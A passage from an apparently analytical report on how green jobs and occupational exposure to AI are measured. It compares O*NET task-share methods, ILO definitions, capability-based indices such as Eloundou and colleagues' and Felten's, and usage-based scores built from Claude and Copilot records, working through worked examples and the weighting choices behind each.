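| Count everyone if any linked O*NET occupation is green | 17.9% |
| Average the linked occupations, weighted by employment | 10.1–12.1% |
| Average the linked occupations equally | 8.7–10.2% |
| Average their green task shares equally | 2.6% |
| Average their green task shares, weighted by employment | 1.5% |

The highest figure is twelve times the lowest, even though the country, the year and the O*NET list are the same. Using task shares accounts for most of the difference, but the choice of crosswalk alone can nearly double the estimate, and it explains most of the gap between published estimates of 17% for the United Kingdom and 40% for the European Union. American researchers have a milder version of this problem. Bowen and colleagues assumed that workers in a broad occupation were spread evenly across the narrower ones within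 it, while Cox counted a broad occupation as green if at least 20% of its job advertisements were for green ones.

There is some evidence that the narrow counts do not mostly fall inside the broad ones, which suggests that the methods differ in more than how tightly they draw the boundary of green work. Østergaard and colleagues used records linking Danish workers to their employers to check whether different methods picked out the same people. Of all the workers whom any method classified as green, only 1.8% were green by both industry and occupation. The industry method found only 0.4% of Danish workers to be green and the O*NET method 3.7%, so the overlap had to be small, but it could have been several times larger.

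Vona and colleagues found a more encouraging correlation of about 0.5 between their task shares and the BLS's green shares by industry. Apostel and Barslund consider this a relatively high degree of overlap, which is generous, since a correlation of 0.5 means that one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation is also compatible with the Danish result, because two methods can rank industries similarly and still count different workers within them as green.

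### The 2013 international guidelines

The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, convened by the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), sets standards for job statistics. Its 2013 guidelines were meant to make national figures comparable. They separate employment in environmental output from employment in environmental processes, much as the BLS had done, according to *Statistical definition of employment in the environmental sector and green jobs* by ILO statistician Stoevska (2019).

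The guidelines then add a condition that the BLS had rejected. Only jobs that are also decent work, with adequate wages, safe conditions, workers' rights and social protection, count as green jobs. In set notation:

green jobs = (output jobs ∪ process jobs) ∩ decent jobs

Requiring green jobs to be decent can remove most of the total. Apostel and Barslund cite a study of Bangladesh that found 3.54 million jobs in environmental activities, of which only 0.81 million were decent. A recycling plant's jobs could also stop counting as green because the owner cut wages, even if the plant recycled as much as before.

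The ILO's *Proposals for the statistical definition and measurement of green jobs* (2013), a draft for the conference, dealt with this by recommending separate statistics on environmental employment and on decent work, so that users who care only about the environment can ignore the decent work condition. The draft also left it to the experts who maintain the United Nations' environmental accounts to decide which activities help the environment. This spares labor statisticians from defending the choice, as the BLS had to.

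According to the draft, occupation alone is too crude for measuring environmental processes. Its example is a planning engineer who spends part of the week installing recycling equipment and the rest getting permits for ordinary commercial buildings. The ILO proposed asking how much time workers spend on environmental processes and separating those who spend more than half their time on them from those who spend less.

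Albania and Mongolia were among the first countries to try the guidelines, by adding questions to surveys. Stoevska reports that in both countries about a third of workers spent at least some time on environmental output or processes, but fewer than 3% spent more than half their time on them. The half-time rule therefore reduces the count by a factor of more than ten.

### Which tasks are green, and how much each one counts

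Task data lets statisticians count an occupation as partly green, so they no longer have to count all electrical engineers or none. But someone still has to decide which tasks are green. O*NET's developers marked only tasks that reflected new kinds of work associated with the green economy. As Apostel and Barslund point out, the green task share therefore measures how far greening has changed an occupation, not how much the occupation helps the environment. Bus drivers, for example, score zero even if their buses replace many cars. Peters searched O*NET's task descriptions for green keywords instead of using its green labels. This produced the 6% estimate, about twice the figure from O*NET's own green tasks.

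O*NET's list is also old. It last had a major revision in 2011, and O*NET now files the original report under "Retired Initiatives". Scholl and colleagues found that green employment in Portugal fell between 2011 and 2017, but the fall may only reflect newer green work missing from the list.

Several researchers have tried to update O*NET's list of green jobs. In *Identification of an Expanded Inventory of Green Job Titles*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Paliński, Aşık and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 1,067 academic publications for job titles that academics had called green. It found 695, of which 17% matched O*NET titles exactly or almost exactly. O*NET may still cover some of the other 83%, because the comparison used only titles and the same work can have several names. The researchers deliberately gave GPT-4 no definition of a green job, so their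 list shows which jobs academics call green. The list has no employment figures, so it does not change any of the totals.

Delaporte, Escudero and Adamczyk (2025), in *Measuring the Greenness of Jobs in Emerging Economies*, searched online job advertisements in Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Uruguay for 472 green terms. They calculated green tasks as a share of all tasks and skills in each advertisement. This method captures differences between countries and changes over time, which a fixed American list cannot do. However, advertisements often leave out tasks that employers take for granted.

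Delaporte and colleagues' method of grouping occupations is less suited to an official count. They rank occupations by green share and label the bottom fifth "non-green" and the top fifth "darker green". This fixes the proportion of occupations in each group, so it would stay the same even if every occupation became greener.

The remaining decision is how much weight to give each task. The simple share counts all tasks equally, including ones that workers rarely perform. When Vona and colleagues used only the core tasks of each occupation, their national estimate fell by about a third, from about 3% to about 2%.

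Weighting tasks by frequency would also change the result. Bowen and colleagues found that green tasks in enhanced-skills occupations had an average frequency of 2.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.66 for the other tasks. With those weights, the green share for the imaginary town's electrical engineers would drop from 25% to about 21%. This is still not a share of working time, because frequency doesn't measure duration. An engineer might check a meter every hour and redesign a building's power supply once a year, and the redesign could still take more time in total.

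## Scoring occupations by what AI could do

To measure how green an occupation is, researchers label its tasks and average the labels. Most measures of AI exposure work the same way, except that raters judge whether AI could help with each task. Measures built from such judgments are called capability-based. The best-known examples appeared between 2019 and 2023 and concern AI systems that are now obsolete. Economists still rely on them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used three of them in its 2026 exposure categories.

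### Matching AI to human abilities

One early measure is based on abilities instead of tasks. O*NET rates every occupation on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, linked these abilities to ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition and recognizing instrumental music. They chose these ten because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had recorded progress in each since 2010.

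To make the link, they surveyed gig workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small online jobs. The answers gave a number between 0 and 1 for how closely each application is related to each ability, or 520 numbers in all. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten numbers, so an ability that got 0.5 for every application would have an exposure of 5. Felten and colleagues then averaged the 52 abilities for each occupation, giving more weight to those the work relies on most:

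occupation's exposure = sum of (ability's exposure × level × importance) / sum of (level × importance)

O*NET supplies both weights. The level is how much of an ability the work requires, and the importance is how much the ability matters to the work. Suppose there were only two abilities, reasoning with an exposure of 6 and strength with an exposure of 2. Suppose also that level times importance for paralegals is 0.6 for reasoning and 0.1 for strength. Paralegals then score (6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1) / 0.7, or about 5.4. Roofers, with 0.2 for reasoning and 0.6 for strength, score 3.

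The division greatly affects the ranking of occupations that draw on many abilities. Before the division, surgeons had the third-highest total and physicists the fourth-highest. Afterward, surgeons ranked 387th and physicists 61st. Surgeons fell further because they also need steady hands and physical stamina, which have little to do with AI.

Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries were at the top of the final ranking, and dancers were last. Surgeons were at the 52nd percentile and slaughterhouse workers at the 2nd. Both jobs require skill in cutting flesh, but surgeons ranked higher because they also have to diagnose and reason.

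Felten and colleagues finally rescaled the scores so that the average occupation scores 0. This makes occupations easy to compare, but the scores are hard to use for a count because the average stays at 0 however capable AI becomes, and the scale has no natural point above which an occupation is exposed.

The scores may also not be very specific to AI. After ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, recalculated them using only language modeling, one of the original ten AI applications. Telemarketers moved to the top of the list, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Dropping applications such as game-playing and image recognition made so little difference that the method is probably measuring how much an occupation depends on thinking, more than its exposure to any particular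 technology, though the authors presented the result as proof of the method's flexibility. *Follow the money* (2024), which proposes a rival measure based on AI startups, makes a related criticism, that abilities are too general to refer to specific job tasks. A paralegal uses written comprehension both to check a contract and to judge a client's mood from an email, and AI may be much better at one than the other.

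### Could AI halve the time?

The most influential measure, which rates tasks directly, comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The paper counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model, or to software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret.

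The raters' instructions describe the model and the worker in some detail. The model takes in and produces text, handles up to 2,000 words at a time and knows nothing about the past year unless someone tells it. The worker has average expertise and a laptop. Raters put each task in one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human contact | Cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
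| E1 | The model alone can halve the time | Applying computing theory to create new technology |
| E2 | The model alone can't, but software built on it could | Prescribing allergy medication |
| E3 | The model would also need to view or create images | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis, which leaves three outcomes: no exposure, direct exposure, and exposure that depends on further software.

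The raters were the researchers, contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in O*NET and was given the occupation for each. The people mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply to several occupations, and they usually didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. This caused some odd results. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers, who cash checks across a counter, and online merchants, who email confirmations. The researchers collected extra ratings where people and GPT-4 disagreed most.

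Human raters and GPT-4 agreed less than the raw agreement rates suggest. They gave the same answer on whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time. But each considered only about 15% of tasks directly exposed, and two raters who picked that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their answers was just 0.22. They agreed much more closely on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without further software. Their answers matched on 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. Even this agreement is not fully independent, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to human ones. With slightly different instructions, GPT-4's average score for an occupation fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

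Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations. Rating a roofer's or a nurse's tasks accurately would require people who do that work.

### The weight on software that doesn't exist yet

To turn the classes into a score for an occupation, a researcher has to decide how much an E2 or E3 task counts compared with an E1 task:

exposure score = (N1 + w × N2) / N

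Here N1 is the number of directly exposed tasks, N2 is the number that need further software or image capabilities, N is the total number of tasks, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Eloundou and colleagues calculated scores with weights of 0, one half and 1, and used one half for most of their results.

Imagine an occupation called claims assistant, whose members handle car insurance claims and have six tasks:

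| Task | Class | w = 0 | w = ½ | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summarize short accident reports | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare claims with current repair prices online | E2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Copy amounts from scanned receipts | E3 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Inspect damaged cars | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interview customers in person | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | | **33%** | **50%** | **67%** |

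Although the raters agreed on every task, the claims assistants' score doubles as the weight goes from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 50%, they count as exposed at weights of one half and 1, but not at 0. Across all real occupations, the average score from human ratings was 14% with a weight of 0, 30% with one half and 46% with 1, so the choice of weight also has a large effect on how many workers count as exposed.

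A weight of 0 suits someone who wants to know what a chatbot can do on its own today. A weight of 1 suits someone planning training courses for the next decade, who can assume that companies will build most of the software worth building. One half is a compromise, which Eloundou and colleagues justify by the extra investment the software would need. It is not an estimate of how much of the software will be built or how much time it will save. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle the weight, because it expresses how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today. This seems right, since a researcher could check an E1 label by timing claims assistants with and without a chatbot, but no experiment would show how much credit to give a tool nobody has made.

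The weight also covers obstacles that have little to do with software. The instructions classify prescribing as E2 because a doctor must still make the final decision, and negotiating contracts as E2 partly because many people would have to accept a new way of doing it. Better software won't necessarily remove either obstacle, but both tasks get the same weight as one that only needs a program to search a company's files.

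The weight of one half also makes the best-known result easy to misread. Eloundou and colleagues report that about 19% of American workers are in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, and about 80% in occupations with at least a tenth exposed. These figures give a weight of one half to tasks exposed only through further software, so an occupation in which every task was exposed that way would score just 50%. The 19% is therefore the share of workers in occupations that score at least 50%, not the share who could use AI for half of their tasks.

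Tasks can also have their own weights. O*NET labels some of an occupation's tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues counted core tasks double for many of their results. If a claims assistant's core tasks are comparing prices, inspecting cars and interviewing customers, the score with a weight of one half drops from 50% to 39%. This weighting doesn't remove every odd result. Eloundou and colleagues note that barbers had "reasonably high exposure" when they left out the importance of each task, presumably because bookkeeping and ordering supplies then counted as much as cutting hair.

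### Rating every task with a language model

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) studied how ChatGPT's release affected the share prices of companies whose employees do exposed work. They kept the test of halving task time and the half weight, but for the main scores they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4, instead of human raters. The model rated all 19,265 tasks and gave a short reason for each answer. It classed 14% as directly exposed and 22% as exposed through further software. The average occupation scored 23%, and 17% of occupations scored zero.

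One objection is that a language model may not have accurate information about what language models can do. Eisfeldt and colleagues reply that it doesn't need this information, because the instructions list the capabilities and the model only matches tasks to the list, as a research assistant would. This answers only part of the objection, since the model must still infer what a task involves from a single sentence. In the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) had the model rate 100 tasks three times, and the answers matched at least 88% of the time. This shows that the ratings are fairly repeatable, but the model could be repeating the same mistakes.

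The first version also treated images differently. Tasks in E3 counted toward the total number of tasks but added nothing to the score. Under that rule, the claims assistant's scanned receipts would add nothing, and the occupation would score 42% instead of 50%. So two research teams can apply what looks like the same test, with the same weight, to the same labels and get different scores.

The 2024 version mainly adds a way to guess whether AI will replace workers or help them. Eisfeldt and colleagues reasoned that AI is more likely to replace people if it can do an occupation's core tasks. If it does only the supplemental ones, workers have more time for the core tasks. Proofreaders and web developers are exposed mostly through core tasks, while financial managers and pharmacy aides are exposed mostly through supplemental ones. Only a sixth of the claims assistant's exposure comes from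 core tasks, so by this reasoning AI would mostly help people in that job.

They tested the idea on job advertisements from January 2022 to August 2023. Occupations with higher exposure had fewer advertisements after ChatGPT's release, and the drop was about two-thirds larger where all the exposure came from core tasks. This is decent evidence that the distinction is useful for comparing occupations. An analyst can't use it to predict what will happen in any one occupation, because a worker may use AI to do a core task faster and stay in charge of it.

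### Matching patents to tasks

The economist Webb scored occupations without using raters to decide what AI can do. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes how Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks. The more the two overlap, the more exposed the occupation. For instance, if many AI patents describe ways to detect defects in images, occupations whose tasks include detecting defects will score higher. Webb used different sets of patents to produce separate scores for AI, ordinary software and robots, each on a scale from 1 to 100. The AI scores were highest for skilled work, unlike those for earlier technologies.

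Patents show what inventors thought worth protecting, so they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the opinion of a survey respondent or a chatbot. But a patent can describe something that never works well or that no one sells, and companies may release a capable model without patenting what it can do. The match also depends on wording, so two tasks that involve the same work can get different scores if O*NET describes one in terms closer to the language used in patents.

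*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of job vacancies by Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, used Webb's scores, an earlier version of Felten's and a third index, because each depends on different assumptions about what AI can do.

### Average and spread

All the measures so far describe American work, but the International Labour Organization (ILO) needed an index for the whole world. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) sampled tasks from the 29,753 in Poland's occupational classification, which is far more detailed than the international one, and surveyed 1,640 workers across all the major occupational groups. International experts then discussed the results over several rounds. An AI model used the results of the survey and the expert discussions to predict scores for the tasks in the international classification. Surveying workers partly addresses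 the weakness that Eloundou and colleagues had admitted in their own ratings.

The ILO index also uses the spread of an occupation's task scores, meaning how much they differ from one another. Two occupations can have the same average but different spreads. The claims assistant has two tasks at 1, two at 0.5 and two at 0, for an average of 0.5. An occupation in which every task scores 0.5 has the same average. AI could take over the claims assistant's letters and leave the car inspections untouched, while in the other occupation no task stands out as safe or as easy to hand over.

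Spread matters most when the average is high. A high average with a small spread means that AI could do much of nearly every task, leaving workers few other tasks to concentrate on. The ILO puts such occupations in its highest category. *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, Gmyrek's chart of the results, shows six categories: not exposed, minimal exposure, and four "gradients" of increasing exposure. About one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% of employment is in the highest gradient, according to a summary of *Generative AI and Jobs*. Anyone who quotes only the larger figure is counting many people whom AI could help with only a few tasks.

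Using the spread improves on a simple average, but it doesn't show which tasks depend on one another. The claims assistant's spread would be the same if AI could inspect the cars but not write the letters, even though the job would change quite differently.

### Where these scores do better than the green count

Unlike the BLS staff who defined green jobs, raters of AI exposure don't have to decide whether a product, or AI itself, is good for anyone. A debt collector's letters and a charity's letters are equally exposed if a chatbot can write both in half the time. Members of Congress could still dispute the label, but someone could check it by timing a few debt collectors as they write letters with and without a chatbot. The weight on further software can't be checked this way, so an agency would have to defend its choice.

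Task scores also avoid counting a whole industry, or everyone at a certain kind of company, as exposed. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculated each company's exposure by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of employees in each. Differences between industries accounted for only 31% of the variation in exposure between companies, so a count that labeled entire industries as exposed would miss most of that variation.

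Exposure scores depend only on the task list, the ratings and the weights, so unlike the revenue-based count of green jobs, they also don't change with prices.

But applying a cut-off to the scores brings back the all-or-nothing problem. If claims assistants as an occupation score above the cut-off, even an assistant who spends every day inspecting cars counts as exposed.

### Three assumptions about work

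Capability-based measures treat an occupation as a list of separate tasks and average the scores across the list, so a change in one task has no effect on the others. Real tasks often depend on each other. A claims assistant won't know what to write in the letter without inspecting the car, and may notice something during the interview that changes the summary of the accident. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks must come before others and that lists may omit skills nobody writes down. They say their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the lists are not a valid description of how people work.

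The scores also ignore bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose letters and summaries make up a third of a claims assistant's tasks but only 10% of the week, while car inspections take up 60% of the week. AI that halves the time for letters and summaries saves 5% of the week. If inspections limit how fast the office can settle claims, that saving may not lead to more settled claims unless staff use the time for inspections. Mouchel and colleagues deal with part of this problem by weighting tasks by their estimated working time. Their AI raters also split every task into two to five steps and base the label on the step that takes up most of the time, so that a quick, easily automated step doesn't make a slow task look exposed. This doesn't cover bottlenecks between tasks, such as the wait for an inspection.

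Finally, a high score doesn't show whether AI will help workers or replace them. Felten and colleagues use telemarketers as an example. Software could suggest what the telemarketer should say next during a call, or a bot could make the call. The exposure is the same in both cases, but the telemarketer may sell more in the first and have no job in the second. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it doesn't specify which will happen, and Eloundou and colleagues use it in the same way. The core-task comparison and the ILO's spread both offer clues, but neither measures what employers do. The BLS, which combines several of these sources, lists all three assumptions among the limits of its own categories.

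### Old scores in current use

The model in the 2023 instructions couldn't look anything up online or read a document of more than 2,000 words without additional software. By 2026, ordinary chatbots could do both. Mouchel and colleagues wrote new instructions for 2026, in which the AI system can browse the web, plan a series of steps and work in office software through the employee's own account. They also point out that employment analysts were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, partly because nobody had designed the original exercise to be repeated.

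Some old scores go out of date faster than others. Under the newer instructions, comparing claims with current repair prices would probably move from E2 to E1. The claims assistant's score would rise from 33% to 50% with a weight of 0, and from 50% to 58% with a weight of one half. With a weight of 1 it would stay at 67%, because the task already counted in full. That score would change only if AI became able to help with tasks that raters had put in E0, such as inspecting the cars.

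The measure by Felten and colleagues is also dated, because its list of applications reflects what researchers were working on in the 2010s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's tracking project had slowed after 2017. Playing video games counts for as much as modeling language, and the list doesn't include writing computer code or carrying out a series of steps without supervision. Updating the list might change the ranking very little, though, since the ranking barely moved when Felten and colleagues dropped nine of the ten applications.

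## Scoring occupations by recorded AI use

Capability-based scores estimate what AI could do, but not whether people use it that way. Records of AI use can help fill this gap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft, which runs the Copilot chatbot, have used their records to score occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined these scores with three capability-based measures in its 2026 exposure categories. The BLS calls the usage-based scores "observed", but they too depend on judgments about which work a conversation matches and how much it should count.

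### From a Claude conversation to an occupation

Anthropic's measure comes from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory 2026). It uses records from August and November 2025 of conversations on the Claude.ai website and requests that other companies' software sent to Claude through an application programming interface (API). An AI classifier matches the records to O*NET tasks. When several tasks are almost the same, Massenkoff and McCrory split the count among them.

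Mouchel and colleagues, who used the results to adjust their own index, give the formula for each task:

task score = A × B × automation weight

A is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related records, and 0 otherwise. That threshold is about 0.0025% of traffic, and it protects users' privacy and screens out unreliable counts. B is 1 if the task's score from Eloundou and colleagues is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With exposure through further software given its usual weight of one half, every task passes except those in the "no exposure" class. The automation weight runs from 0.5 to 1:

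automation weight = ½ + ½ × (automated conversations + API requests) / (all work conversations + API requests)

In an automated conversation, the user hands the task to Claude instead of working through it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory give automated use more weight because they expect it to affect jobs more. They then average the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of its share of working time.

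The imaginary claims assistants can serve as an example again, with invented numbers of records:

| Task | Share of week | Eloundou score | Records | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions | 5% | 1 | 400 conversations, half automated | 0.75 |
| Summarize short accident reports | 5% | 1 | 200 conversations, none automated | 0.5 |
| Compare claims with current repair prices online | 10% | 0.5 | 60 conversations | 0 |
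| Copy amounts from scanned receipts | 5% | 0.5 | 1,000 API requests | 1 |
| Inspect damaged cars | 60% | 0 | 150 conversations, none automated | 0 |
| Interview customers in person | 15% | 0 | None | 0 |

The occupation scores 11%. Comparing prices adds nothing to the score because it has too few records. Inspecting cars has enough records, from people who upload photos of dents, but it fails the second condition.

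Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability", since computer and mathematical occupations score 33% as a group, while 94% of their tasks are within reach of a language model according to the Eloundou ratings. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the group would score only about half even if people used Claude for all of those tasks but always worked on them together with it.

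The formula also treats every API request as automated, which is not always right. If the hypothetical law firm's drafting tool used Claude through the API, each draft would count as fully automated, even though a paralegal then checks and corrects it.

### A 2023 judgment in a measure of use

The second condition makes Anthropic's measure depend on ratings from 2023, which were based on a much more limited model. A task rated "no exposure" scores zero however often people use Claude for it. Without this condition, car inspections would score 0.5 and the claims assistants' total would rise from 11% to 41%.

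So far the condition excludes little recorded use. Massenkoff and McCrory report that only 3% of Claude use is for tasks rated unexposed. But that share could grow as AI becomes able to do tasks that the 2023 raters ruled out, and the measure would then miss the changes an agency would most want to detect.

The condition also makes it harder to use Anthropic's measure to check the older scores. No task rated unexposed in 2023 can have a positive usage score, because the formula excludes such tasks. Mouchel and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only the tasks that pass the condition. Among these tasks, the 2023 ratings were barely better than chance at ranking tasks with recorded use above those without.

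On the other hand, the condition avoids the dispute over how much weight to give software that doesn't exist yet. A task that needs such software meets the condition just as a directly exposed task does, and its score then depends on how people use Claude for it.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made "judgment calls" at every step, and they name the 2023 ratings as something to update. They also tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. That is reassuring for anyone comparing occupations, but less so for an agency counting jobs above a cut-off, since all the scores can rise or fall without changing the ranking.

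### From Copilot conversations to work activities

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) developed Microsoft's measure in *Working with AI*. They took about 100,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched these to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share, rather than to tasks, which belong to particular occupations.

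Each conversation gets two sets of labels, one for what the user is trying to do and one for what the AI does. For example, if someone asks how to fix a leaking pipe, the user is trying to make a repair and the AI is explaining how. The AI model GPT-4o summarizes the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of O*NET's activities. The researchers rank all 332 activities by how similar they are to the summaries, and GPT-4o then marks whether each one applies. On average, a conversation matches about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. In 40% of conversations, the two sides have no activity in common.

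Tomlinson and colleagues count an activity as "covered" if it makes up at least 0.05% of use, with each conversation divided equally among its activities. They then adjust for how well Copilot did. The completion rate is the share of an activity's conversations in which the AI completed what the user asked for, as judged by another AI classifier. Scope is the share in which Copilot showed that it could help with, or do, at least a moderate part of the activity. Completion and scope can differ a lot. For example, Copilot can complete a reporter's request for a synonym, but finding a synonym is a tiny part of writing an article.

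The score for user goals adds up the covered activities of an occupation:

score = sum of (completion rate × scope × weight of the activity in the occupation)

Suppose writing has a weight of 0.3 for claims assistants, Copilot completes 90% of writing requests, and half of the writing conversations have at least moderate scope. Writing then adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.135, to the occupation's score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate a second score for AI actions in the same way, leaving out physical tasks, and average the two scores.

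Media and communication workers have the highest average score of any group of occupations, at 0.38. Some results are odd. Legal support workers, who include paralegals, score 0.06, slightly below construction trades workers at 0.07. Coverage affects the scores more than completion or scope does, so the most likely reason is that some of the legal support workers' main activities fell below the 0.05% threshold.

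Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered, which makes occupations easier to compare. They warn that the size of the scores depends strongly on this choice, although the ranking does not. A national total based on the scores would therefore also depend on the threshold.

The classifiers are also imperfect. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When people labeled the work activities in a sample of conversations, they agreed with each other at 0.51 and with the classifier at 0.40. In a check on other chat data, people agreed with each other at only 0.25 on whether the AI had completed a request. User feedback gives the completion rates some support, since users more often gave a thumbs up for activities that the classifier rated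 as completed.

### Whose work is in the records?

Neither company's records show the user's occupation. Classifiers match each conversation to a kind of work based on its text. An accountant who asks Claude to write a short program adds to the count for a programming task, and a landlord who asks Copilot to explain a clause in a lease adds to the count for an activity that lawyers and paralegals perform. Anthropic keeps only conversations that appear to be for work, which removes many students and hobbyists, but the accountant's request still counts as programming. Microsoft has no such filter, so personal use counts whenever it resembles a work activity. For API requests, the user may be a customer of another company whose software calls Claude in the background.

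This matters less for the stated purpose of Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, which was to estimate where AI is applicable. A landlord's successful conversation with AI is some evidence that AI could help a paralegal explain a lease, but it doesn't show that any paralegal has used AI.

Classifiers may also be biased toward generic descriptions. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat records with a representative survey of workers and found that classifiers assign too many chats to broad activities that many occupations share. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports an example from that work. More than 15% of chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT were matched to editing written materials or documents, but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that have this task. Part of the difference may be real, since people in many jobs edit documents even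 where O*NET doesn't list the task. But in that case the classifier has wrongly attributed their use to editors.

Low recorded use is just as hard to interpret. Only 7.6% of the roughly 17,000 tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to Anthropic's data had a positive score. The rest scored zero, which means only that Claude had too little recorded use that met the conditions. Some of these are tasks nobody does with AI. For others, workers may use ChatGPT or a specialized product. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of legal professionals, who rely on services built for their field. Some tasks may also be too rare to reach 100 records, even if most people who do them use Claude.

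### How much the platform matters

Yin and Ogut studied how much the choice of platform can affect research based on these scores. They began by comparing Claude records from February 2026 with American employment. The table shows some of the largest differences, along with two groups for which the difference is smaller.

| Occupational group | Share of employment | Share of Claude.ai conversations | Share of Claude API use |
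|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Educational instruction and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These are shares of conversations that resemble each group's tasks, though Yin and Ogut treat them as shares of Claude's users in each occupation. The 32.3% includes the accountant's program, for example. Still, misclassification alone can hardly explain such a large imbalance, and it makes sense that programmers use Claude more than truck drivers do.

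They then ran the same statistical analysis with different usage-based scores, using 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, for 2015 to 2024. For each score, they estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. They did this to test how much the choice of score mattered, and did not mean the results as estimates of AI's effect on jobs. If the scores measured a fixed property of occupations, the choice should make little difference.

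With the unadjusted scores, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) went with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, depending on the source and date of the scores. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Both came from Claude.ai, the smallest from the December 2024 records and the largest from the February 2026 records. Microsoft's scores gave 0.19 and Anthropic's published measure gave 0.14.

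The scores cover different occupations, so each analysis used between 8.6 million and 12.3 million survey records, which may explain some of the variation in the estimates. Yin and Ogut's test for whether the estimates differ by more than chance was significant for wages and labor force participation but fell just short of significance for employment.

Yin and Ogut also rebuilt Anthropic's measure separately for Claude.ai conversations and for API requests, which they call the consumer and enterprise channels. In all three periods they could compare, exposure was associated with lower employment in the consumer version and higher employment in the enterprise version. They attribute this to the different mix of occupations in each channel, since the company, models and classifier are the same.

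The opposite signs are weaker evidence than they seem. None of the enterprise estimates differed significantly from zero, and only one of the three consumer estimates was significant at the 5% level. When Yin and Ogut used the enterprise channel's conversation shares directly, without Anthropic's formula, the estimates were also negative. The channels may differ in which occupations they reach and in which tasks people in the same occupation use Claude for.

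### Adjusting the records to match the workforce

To correct for the mix of occupations, Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's score by how overrepresented it is on the platform:

adjusted score = score / (share of conversations / share of employment)

The estimated link with employment shrank by 42% for Microsoft's scores, from 0.19 to 0.11 percentage points. It shrank by 93% for Anthropic's, from 0.14 to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yin and Ogut expected Microsoft's scores to change less because those scores are closer to the makeup of the workforce.

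The adjustment probably goes too far, however, because it suits a score that rises in proportion to the number of conversations. Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's measure that way, but under the published formula, a task with 100 records can score as much as one with 100,000. For example, if an occupation scores 75% and has nine times its expected share of conversations, the adjustment cuts its score to about 8%, although it might well have scored 75% with a ninth of the conversations. Microsoft's threshold causes a similar problem.

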